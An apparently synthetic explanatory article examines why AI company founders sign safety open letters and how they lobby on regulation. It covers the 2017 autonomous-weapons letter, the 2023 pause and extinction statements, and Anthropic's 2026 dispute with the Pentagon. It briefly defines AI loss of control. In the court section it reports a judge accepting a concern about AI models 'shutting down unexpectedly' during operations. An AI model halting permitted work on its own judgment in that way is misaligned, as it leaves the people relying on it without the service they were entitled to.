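# AI company founders and the public debate on AI risk: why they sign safety letters and where they disagree on regulation

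## Who the founders are and what an open letter does

Founders of artificial intelligence companies have been among the most vocal in warning that AI could do great harm, and also among the most effective opponents of laws meant to prevent it. Much of the debate has taken place in open letters, which are short public texts that ask for something or state a belief and list the people who signed. Founders signed one about autonomous weapons in 2017. In 2023 they signed, or chose not to sign, letters about a pause in AI development and about human extinction. By late 2026 the heads of several of the largest AI companies were asking for slower progress. Over the same period, founders lobbied for and against bills in Europe and the United States.

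A founder's warning about AI is hard to weigh as evidence, because founders know their technology better than almost anyone outside their companies but also stand to gain or lose a great deal from how lawmakers and the public see it.

The warnings concern several dangers. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in extinction, while others find that implausible. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists examples ranging from ordinary crime and manipulation to cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. A founder who worries about misuse but dismisses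 loss of control, or the reverse, can still sign a letter about "AI risk" in general.

### Founders with different businesses

The best-known founders run frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind (which Google bought in 2014), and Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic. Anthropic began in 2021 when its founders left OpenAI. It has long presented itself as more safety-minded than the other leading companies (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). These labs mostly sell access to models that stay on computers they control, so they can watch how customers use a model and can withdraw it.

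A company that releases open-weight models gives up control over them. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, and the developer cannot recall them. Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral and Liang Wenfeng of the Chinese company DeepSeek are founders of such companies. A law that holds developers responsible for what strangers do with a model threatens their whole way of doing business, while for a frontier lab it may be an expense. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports that Mensch played down apocalyptic risks and predicted that Mistral would catch up with the American giants within months. If that prediction came true, Mistral would also be a frontier lab, so these groups can overlap.

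Far more founders build products on a large model that they rent from a lab or download openly, rather than training their own. Winston Weinberg, for example, co-founded Harvey, which sells lawyers an assistant that relies on other companies' models. These founders want cheap models and many suppliers. They may not mind a law that applies only to the companies training the biggest models, unless they expect it to raise prices or to cover them later.

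A few founders started companies whose declared purpose is safety research. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with the stated plan of building a safe superintelligent system before selling anything else. An industry-wide delay in product launches harms a company like that comparatively little.

Investors and hired executives also sign these letters, and press reports often lump them in with founders. Investors own parts of many AI companies. Marc Andreessen's firm backs startups across the industry, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put money into DeepMind and Anthropic and has also funded work on AI risk. Hired executives, such as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki or Microsoft's technology chief Kevin Scott, can speak with great authority about the technology, but they did not start their companies and usually cannot set the direction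 alone.

The word "startup" is used for companies of very different sizes. Journalists still sometimes apply it to Anthropic and OpenAI, which earn billions of dollars a year. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion, three years after its launch. *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine* (Baba Aissa, 2026) called this the largest funding round by any European technology company. A ten-person company that pays one of these firms for every query is also a startup. When a politician says that "startup founders" oppose or support a bill, it is useful to ask which founders, because a rule that costs the ten-person company its margin may be a negligible expense for its supplier.

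### How an open letter works

Most people who sign an open letter did not write it. The best-documented example is the pause letter, published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk. It asked for a six-month stop to training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign. So a founder who signs is typically endorsing a finished text that someone else wrote, and one who refuses may object to only one paragraph. Companies sometimes organise letters too, and those reflect the drafters' own interests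 more directly.

Organisers recruit the first signatories privately. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported that the institute personally contacted hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures, and collected their signatures, weeks before publication. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, did something similar with its extinction statement of May 2023, a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the text then reached the major labs, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Approaching experts first makes sense because a lab chief would look eccentric signing alone, and Hinton's signature makes the decision look prudent.

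Famous signers bring a letter news coverage. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put prizewinning scientists and lab heads in its opening sentence and noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. It also said that the organisers had verified signers by email or personal contact. Such checks matter because when someone leaked the pause letter on social media before its release, pranksters added the names of people who had never agreed to sign.

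One stated aim of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the severe risks seriously. A view becomes common knowledge when the people who hold it also know that the others hold it, and know that the others know this. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that many people in AI had voiced such worries only in private. A founder who is afraid of being the only worried person in the industry can learn from a list of signatures that others are worried too, and can point to the list when investors ask why the company is being careful.

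#### Why the wording is vague

A longer open letter gives people more reasons not to sign. One reason Hendrycks gave for keeping the extinction statement to 22 words was that "people might object to small details" (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). In Fast Company's *OpenAI insiders' latest open letter is a warning against AI*, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that large groups of signers disagree strongly about what each will put their name to, and that the language becomes vague as a result.

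In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who blogs as thezvi, described a trade-off between how explicit a letter is and how many important people will sign it. He thought each level of explicitness had a maximum number of such signers, which a skilled drafter could get close to. The letter he was discussing, which employees of several labs signed in July 2026, referred to buying time "to address emerging risks". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as likely to kill everyone, objected that a casual reader would take the phrase to mean present-day security failures, while a signer could mean the displacement of humanity by machines. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought the drafters had chosen well. They may both be right, because ambiguity attracts more signatures but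 makes it harder to know what each signer believes.

#### What a signature commits a signer to

An open letter normally doesn't legally commit its signers to anything. It has no enforcement clause, and a chief executive who signs as an individual doesn't bind the company. It matters whether the signers are companies or individuals, because a company and its employees may disagree about a text. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, compared a letter from the summer of 2026 signed by companies with another signed by individual employees.

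A signature does not reliably show agreement. Struckman and Kupiec, then at MIT, emailed 143 early signers of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of getting a six-month pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read all of it. The signers shared a wish to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The sample is small and self-selected, and it included few company heads, so it provides little direct evidence about founders. A founder with investors and lawyers probably reads more carefully than a professor does. But the institute accepted partial agreement and said so in its FAQ.

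The security expert Bruce Schneier is a clearer example, because the extinction statement he signed was only one sentence long. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier explained that he signed it even though he didn't believe AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had read it as a claim that AI belongs in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and had passed over the word "extinction". Since even a careful writer can do that with a 22-word statement, a founder's signature is not reliable evidence of how dangerous the founder thinks AI is.

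A signer's own explanation is much better evidence of why they signed than the signature alone, but few signers add one. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the July 2026 employees' letter on its first day, when it had 1,134 signers. Of these, 267 were anonymous and 70 had left a public comment.

A founder who signs an open letter creates a public record that journalists, senators and rival founders can cite against them years later, for example when they testify against a bill. A missing signature is harder to interpret. The founder may disagree with the warning or the remedy, or may just be tired of letters. Mitchell told Fast Company about not signing several letters, despite agreeing with them, out of something like fatigue.

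### Why a founder might sign

People who follow this debate usually explain a founder's signature in one of three ways: the founder believes the warning, the founder's company profits from it, or signing required so little of the founder that it needs no special reason. Some economic terms help distinguish these explanations, and a restaurant can illustrate all of the terms.

Suppose a large restaurant that competes with street carts asks the town council to require a €20,000 ventilation system of everyone who sells hot food. The restaurant will have to pay too, but it can spread the bill over hundreds of tables, and the carts will close. Supporting a rule that burdens you because it burdens your competitors more is called raising rivals' costs. Now suppose the council knows nothing about ventilation, so it adopts the restaurant's draft and later lets the restaurant advise on inspections.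 This is regulatory capture, which *Brainrot* (2026) describes as a process that turns regulation away from the public interest and towards particular groups. Capture doesn't require bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that a concentrated industry has more money and more reason to influence the rules than a scattered public does. AI technology moves fast and AI companies know far more than their regulators, two conditions that, according to the same paper, strengthen the pull towards capture.

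The same restaurant would also like customers to believe that its kitchen is clean. A sign in the window is worthless as evidence, because a filthy restaurant can hang the same sign. A glass wall between the kitchen and dining room is better evidence. Suppose it costs €200 a month and brings in €1,000 of extra business if diners like what they see. A clean restaurant gains €800, while a dirty one pays €200 and loses its customers. The wall is a costly signal, and it is credible because only a clean restaurant gains by building it. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) traces this logic to the economist Michael Spence, who introduced it in 1973. People act only when they expect to benefit on balance, so an action that would not benefit a pretender identifies someone who is not pretending. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), which covers companies' environmental claims, counts endorsing a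 voluntary framework or publishing a pledge among the costless signals. Most open letters seem to belong in that category too, along with the sign in the window.

If founders act out of conviction, we would expect them to sign letters whose demands would hurt their own companies, and to give the same warnings before and after they have something to sell. After signing, we would expect them to support binding rules, let outsiders inspect their work, or give up revenue for the sake of caution. They would not necessarily stop building. The Future of Life Institute believed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, and a founder in that position would keep racing while asking for a rule that slows everyone. This view is reasonable but also very convenient for founders, so it is hard to refute their conviction from conduct alone. Conviction can also explain why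 some founders refuse to sign, since they may sincerely think that openly available models are safer than secret ones.

If founders act from commercial interest, their positions on regulation would depend on their business. Frontier-lab founders would favour licences, audits and other duties with large fixed costs, open-weight founders would fight restrictions on release, and founders who rent their models would resist anything that raises the price of access. Their positions would shift when their business did. After signing a letter, they would lobby for clauses that hurt competitors and against clauses that constrain their own companies. Signing could also serve as marketing. Meyer suspected that the extinction statement appealed to lab chiefs because it exaggerated the apparent power of their product without limiting what they could do next. Founders with this motive would be enthusiastic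 about dramatic warnings even where no rule is in prospect.

If founders sign because signing commits them to little, the wording of the letter should matter more than the identity of the founder. Nearly all of them should sign short statements about distant dangers, and fewer should sign once a text contains a date, a threshold or a duty for the signer. Signing should rarely lead to new spending, a delayed product or a particular stance on the next bill. A signer can still be completely sincere, as Schneier's signature shows. This explanation claims only that a signature reveals little, and one of the other two explanations can also apply to the same founder.

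A founder's motives are hardest to judge when a large lab supports an expensive safety law. Willingness to bear the expense looks like sincere concern about safety, but if the law would hurt smaller competitors more, a founder who cares only about market share would support it too. Evidence that distinguishes these motives has to come from losses that fall hardest on the founder's own company, such as a delay that rivals do not share or a lost contract that another company picks up.

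## Autonomous weapons: the 2017 founders' letter and Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In August 2017 more than a hundred founders of robotics and AI companies signed an open letter that warned the United Nations about such weapons and asked governments for a rule on them. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model Claude in autonomous weapons, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal agencies and defence contractors.

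### The founders' letter of 2017

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, organised the letter and announced it at a large AI conference in Melbourne. The signers addressed the member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017) reports that 123 countries had agreed the previous December to hold formal discussions on autonomous weapons, and 19 already wanted a ban. The talks were due to start on 21 August, the day of the letter's release, but the UN postponed them because a few countries had not paid their fees.

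The founders wrote that they felt "especially responsible" because others could turn their technology into weapons. They welcomed the UN's new group of government experts and offered their engineers' advice. They warned that autonomous weapons could become a third revolution in warfare, with fighting on a larger scale than ever and too fast for people to follow. They also warned that despots and terrorists could use the weapons against civilians, and that hackers could make them behave in unintended ways. The founders ended by imploring governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

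That request stops short of a ban. Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than its press release, which said the group wanted an international ban on the weapons' use. A founder who preferred strict limits to a ban could therefore sign the letter, even though most newspaper readers would read that the founder wanted "killer robots" banned.

Sources differ on the number of signers. IEEE Spectrum counted 116 founders from 26 countries at the launch, while *Open Letter to UN*, a page from Walsh's university, UNSW, gives 137 founders from 28 countries. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) shows 110 signatures. Late additions probably explain UNSW's higher figure.

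The best-known signers were Elon Musk, who signed as founder of Tesla, SpaceX and OpenAI, and the DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Several others were primarily academics, including Yoshua Bengio, who signed as a founder of Element AI, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who signed as a founder of Nnaisense. Stuart Russell, also an academic and the founder of the company Bayesian Logic, supported the letter publicly. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of what businesspeople thought than the label "founders" suggests.

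Ryan Gariepy of the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics signed first. He said that autonomous weapons were "on the cusp of development" and could harm innocent people and destabilise the world. Bengio told the Future of Life Institute that using AI in such weapons offended his sense of ethics and would probably lead to dangerous escalation. He also feared that it would hold back AI's good applications, a worry that founders can also have for commercial reasons. Russell compared swarms of small lethal drones to weapons of mass destruction. Conn quoted no explanation from Musk or Suleyman. Musk had told American state governors a month earlier that AI threatened civilisation, but he was warning about AI in general.

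### What the signers stood to lose

Some signers had military customers. Musk's SpaceX launched satellites for the US military and intelligence agencies, and Clearpath sold unmanned vehicles to military researchers. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have affected SpaceX's launch business. It would have mattered even less to Esben Østergaard's Universal Robots, which made robot arms for factories, or to Jérôme Monceaux's Aldebaran, which made the small humanoid robots Nao and Pepper, and DeepMind sold no weapons.

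Clearpath had more at stake, because the kind of vehicle it made could carry a gun. In 2014 it had promised not to build weapons that take humans out of the decision, while continuing to serve military customers in other ways. UNSW described it as the only company that had formally called for a ban before the 2017 letter. By signing the letter, Gariepy repeated a commitment that already limited what Clearpath could sell.

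The letter did little to bind the other signers. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the blog post presenting the new principles. That summer Musk's newer company, xAI, accepted a Pentagon contract, as did Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. None of this violated the letter, in which the signers had asked governments to act but had promised nothing about their own customers.

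### Founders who build weapons, and the UN talks

Palmer Luckey co-founded Anduril, an American company that makes drones and other autonomous military systems, in 2017, the year of the letter. In talks and interviews, he has argued that China and Russia will build autonomous weapons regardless, and that a democracy with large numbers of cheap ones can deter an attack that it could not stop with a few expensive ships and aircraft. He also points out that armies have long used weapons that act without human approval, such as landmines, and he sees nothing moral about keeping a landmine unable to tell a school bus from a tank. He thinks elected governments, not technology executives, should decide how a country fights.

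Luckey has as clear a commercial interest in his conclusion as any founder in this debate, but that doesn't make his arguments bad. His point about landmines is a good reply to anyone who objects to autonomy as such. It is less convincing against Gariepy's and Russell's worries, which were about instability and how many people a small group could kill. His argument about rivals works best against a country or company that holds back alone. The 2017 signers wanted an agreement among governments, which would avoid that problem if governments could check that others were complying. Checking would be difficult, since a software update might turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

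The founders wrote in 2017 that "we do not have long to act", but governments have moved slowly. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

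### Anthropic's two exceptions

While the UN talks continued, the US military became a large buyer of general-purpose AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains the fullest account of the dispute that followed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor block a use that broke the terms.

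In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, spent the winter exchanging draft contract language with Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives a different kind of reason for each exception. It describes mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, but objects to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that today's models are not reliable enough and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. A more reliable model could remove the second objection. On autonomous weapons, Anthropic therefore asked for less than Bengio had in 2017, when he compared them to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

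On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Two days after the meeting, Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

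On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

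### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the announcements against Anthropic. Sam Altman posted that the Pentagon agreed with two of OpenAI's principles, a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI claimed, without offering proof, to have achieved what Anthropic couldn't.

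The contract terms quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) help explain how the company got a deal. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the phrase that Anthropic had rejected. The clause on autonomous weapons prohibits the system from independently directing them only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. In the published excerpt, however, the clause on autonomous weapons does not specify a date.

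OpenAI's other safeguards are technical. It runs the models only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety filters, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the users. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which the deal does not cover. These safeguards differ meaningfully from Anthropic's purely contractual limits. But outsiders can't check how well the filters work, and a model in the cloud could still help choose targets for a weapon elsewhere.

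OpenAI's surveillance terms were weaker at first. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim to have prevented mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially bought personal data. This suggests that the critics had found a real gap.

OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic, and asked it to offer every lab the same terms. But Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies", Fortune (2026) reported. Altman responded, without naming Anthropic, that it is bad for society when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. OpenAI may have sincerely wanted to calm the dispute, to take a rival's customer, or both.

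### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of the signers gave their names. By 10 March Fortune put the figure at nearly 900, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at almost a thousand.

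These signers ran a risk that most founders had not run in 2017, because they were asking their own employers to turn down a powerful customer. Many stayed anonymous, which suggests they knew the risk. They had limited success. OpenAI made its deal on the day of Axios's first count, though it says the deal respects both limits. In April more than 560 Google employees, including over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. By then Google was reportedly close to its own classified deal. The employees addressed Pichai, a hired executive, because Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google and no longer had the final say over its customers.

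### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She considered two facts inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage: Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

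The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority found no retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that is honest about the restrictions it enforces, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

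Both rulings stand for now. The practical position is similar to the one MeriTalk described after earlier split decisions in April. The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts and forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for it, but other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in their other business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed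 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the refusal cost and what it earned

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Defense News reported that the company claimed to have already lost billions in business. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for work with the US Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it.

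Anthropic had reasons to give a high figure in court and to sound calm elsewhere. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) assured customers on 5 March that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of them. The court figure and this assurance could both be true, because the estimate of billions assumed that Hegseth's ban on all business with defence contractors would take full effect, and Lin blocked that ban within a month. The actual loss by late 2026 is probably nearer to hundreds of millions of dollars than to many billions, but this is a rough guess, and outsiders can't see the contracts Anthropic never got.

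The gain in reputation is even harder to measure. Nearly a thousand employees of two competitors publicly sided with Anthropic on the two disputed uses, which is valuable because Anthropic competes with those companies for researchers. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians and technology trade associations filed court briefs supporting Anthropic. But the administration's hostility also did harm, since investors raised concerns while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

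The refusal is better evidence of sincerity than a signature on the 2017 letter, mainly because Amodei knew the threatened penalties before he refused in public. Anthropic alone bore the loss while a competitor took the work, so the refusal is hard to explain as a way of burdening rivals. A founder interested only in revenue could have accepted "all lawful uses" with some reassuring clauses. Amodei may have hoped that Hegseth was bluffing, or expected that public admiration would make up for the lost sales. Even so, he risked a great deal for two restrictions that, by Anthropic's own account, had not affected a single government mission. The refusal shows that he cared about those two uses, but it is much weaker evidence that he believes his warnings about human extinction.

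Public statements, as well as refusals, can show commitment. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic mostly for criticising it in public, and might otherwise have reached a quiet compromise over the contract. The founders who signed the 2017 letter could speak freely because no powerful customer minded what they said. Some of them may have been just as sincere as Amodei, but for most of them signing did not test that sincerity. Gariepy is the exception, because Clearpath had given up a possible line of business three years before he signed.

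## Two letters of 2023: the call for a pause and the statement on extinction

In 2017, founders asked governments to restrain weapons that few of the founders built. Two open letters in the spring of 2023 concerned the AI industry's main product. The pause letter appeared in late March, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and two weeks after it released GPT-4. It asked the leading labs to stop part of their work. The heads of those labs did not sign it, but they did sign the extinction statement of 30 May, which made no specific request of them.

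### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months that included "all key actors", and for a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange that quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by independent specialists, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody in 2023 knew how to show that a large language model met this standard, so a lab chief who read the phrase literally could expect pressure for a second pause when the first ended.

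The letter also asks legislators for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Its proposed pause does not cover AI development in general. One passage is directed at OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast the computation used to create them grows. The letter replies, "We agree. That point is now."

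The pause letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a rough measure of power. But OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so other labs could only guess where the limit was.

The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures, while Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 within two months. The lower figure may cover only signatures the institute has checked. Over 1,800 chief executives signed in the first days, according to the institute's FAQ, which gave no information on what their companies did.

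### The founders who signed

Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that the first 1,100 signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reproduced the top of the list, which also includes Jaan Tallinn, Connor Leahy, who heads the AI safety company Conjecture, and two founders of companies outside AI, Evan Sharp of Pinterest and Chris Larsen of Ripple. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) includes, further down, founders of small AI companies such as Louis Rosenberg of Unanimous AI, Daniel Langkilde of Kognic and Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble. None of these small companies was training anything close to GPT-4, so a pause would not have interrupted their work. Preamble sells protection against misuse of language models, so public worry about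 AI could even bring it customers.

Mostaque gave his reasons in a post that PetaPixel's *Elon Musk and Tech Experts Call for a Pause* (2023) reproduced. He disagreed with parts of the letter, but Nvidia's new H100 chips were about to speed up the race, and he thought it unsafe to go faster when the people building the systems considered them a possible existential risk. He wrote that it was "time to take a breath, coordinate and carry on", and added that the pause was only for the largest models. Stability AI was best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and its language models were much smaller than GPT-4, so the pause would have applied to his larger competitors.

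Musk's timing was more awkward, because he had incorporated an AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) said that he was reportedly backing a ChatGPT competitor called "TruthGPT" soon after the letter appeared. A ceiling at GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded and then left, from training stronger models, and it would have given late starters an advantage by letting them train up to OpenAI's level.

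But the commercial explanation is weaker than the dates suggest. Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and its first model, released in November, was less capable than GPT-4. A pause from March to September would have done little for him. Amodei and Hassabis, whose models also trailed GPT-4, could have gained more from it, and they refused to sign. Musk had also funded work on AI risk long before he founded xAI. According to *williamkiely's shortform*, which cites a book by Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, Musk pledged the institute $10 million in its early days. He probably believed the warning and also wanted to build the technology himself, as he had when he helped to start OpenAI.

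Tallinn co-founded the institute, so people learned nothing new about his views from his signature. But he had invested in Anthropic, and a long halt to frontier training would probably have reduced the value of that investment. Of the well-known signers, he may have had the most to lose if the labs had complied.

### Why the heads of the labs refused

The Decoder reported that when the letter had 1,125 signatures, three DeepMind researchers had signed it but nobody from OpenAI had. Hassabis later explained why he refused to sign to Sebastian Mallaby for the biography *The Infinity Machine*, in a passage quoted by williamkiely. Hassabis argued that only the signers would have stopped, when "you need the whole world to pause, including China", and that nobody could monitor a pause.

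He also thought a pause could make things worse. He imagined a ten-year moratorium on AI during which chips and data centres kept improving. At the end, a gifted programmer in a garage would have the computing power of a data centre. Many unknown competitors would then replace the few leading labs, whose heads at least knew one another.

This second argument depends heavily on the ten years. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years but only about 19 percent in the six months the letter asked for. The first argument is harder to answer. The institute replied in its FAQ that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That addresses the fear of losing a race but doesn't explain who would inspect the labs.

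Some people with less at stake also declined to sign. After leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton gave nearly the same reason as Hassabis. *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) quotes him as saying that if people in America stopped, "people in China wouldn't". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused because he thought the letter far too mild and wanted governments to shut down frontier development altogether, by force if necessary.

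Altman addressed the letter at a Senate hearing on 16 May. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but he thought a fixed pause was the wrong approach and preferred audits and safety tests. If his account of OpenAI's plans was accurate, the company may have come close to observing the proposed pause, while remaining free to change its mind and avoiding any outside check. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, which it released in December as a competitor to GPT-4. In 2026, Amodei called for slower progress but still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023.

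No lab announced a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted the letter's sentence about a government moratorium in support of his bill to halt construction of data centres, but williamkiely pointed out that the letter had called for a different kind of moratorium.

### What signers told two MIT students

Struckman and Kupiec asked early signers what they had hoped to achieve. They did the study in about three weeks for an MIT course, and it was not peer reviewed. They wrote to the first hundred signers with public email addresses and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT, and about 26 percent responded. Signers without time for an interview could fill in a form.

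Everyone in the sample had signed the letter, except for a retired Microsoft vice-president who spoke to the students separately. The sample therefore leaves out people who wanted caution but disliked the proposed pause. Most of the people the students quote by name are academics, and MIT is overrepresented. The study can't show how common any view was among all signers.

A large majority of the interviewees had little hope of a pause and did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies. All of them thought that AI development was moving too fast, and none would leave it entirely to the free market.

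Some signed to influence the developers, whom they mostly did not see as villains. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought the companies were caught in a competition in which none trusted the others to stop. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, believed the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others wanted to push regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said the robot ethicist Alan Winfield. Many simply wanted the public to notice, and they thought the letter had already achieved that when they spoke to the students.

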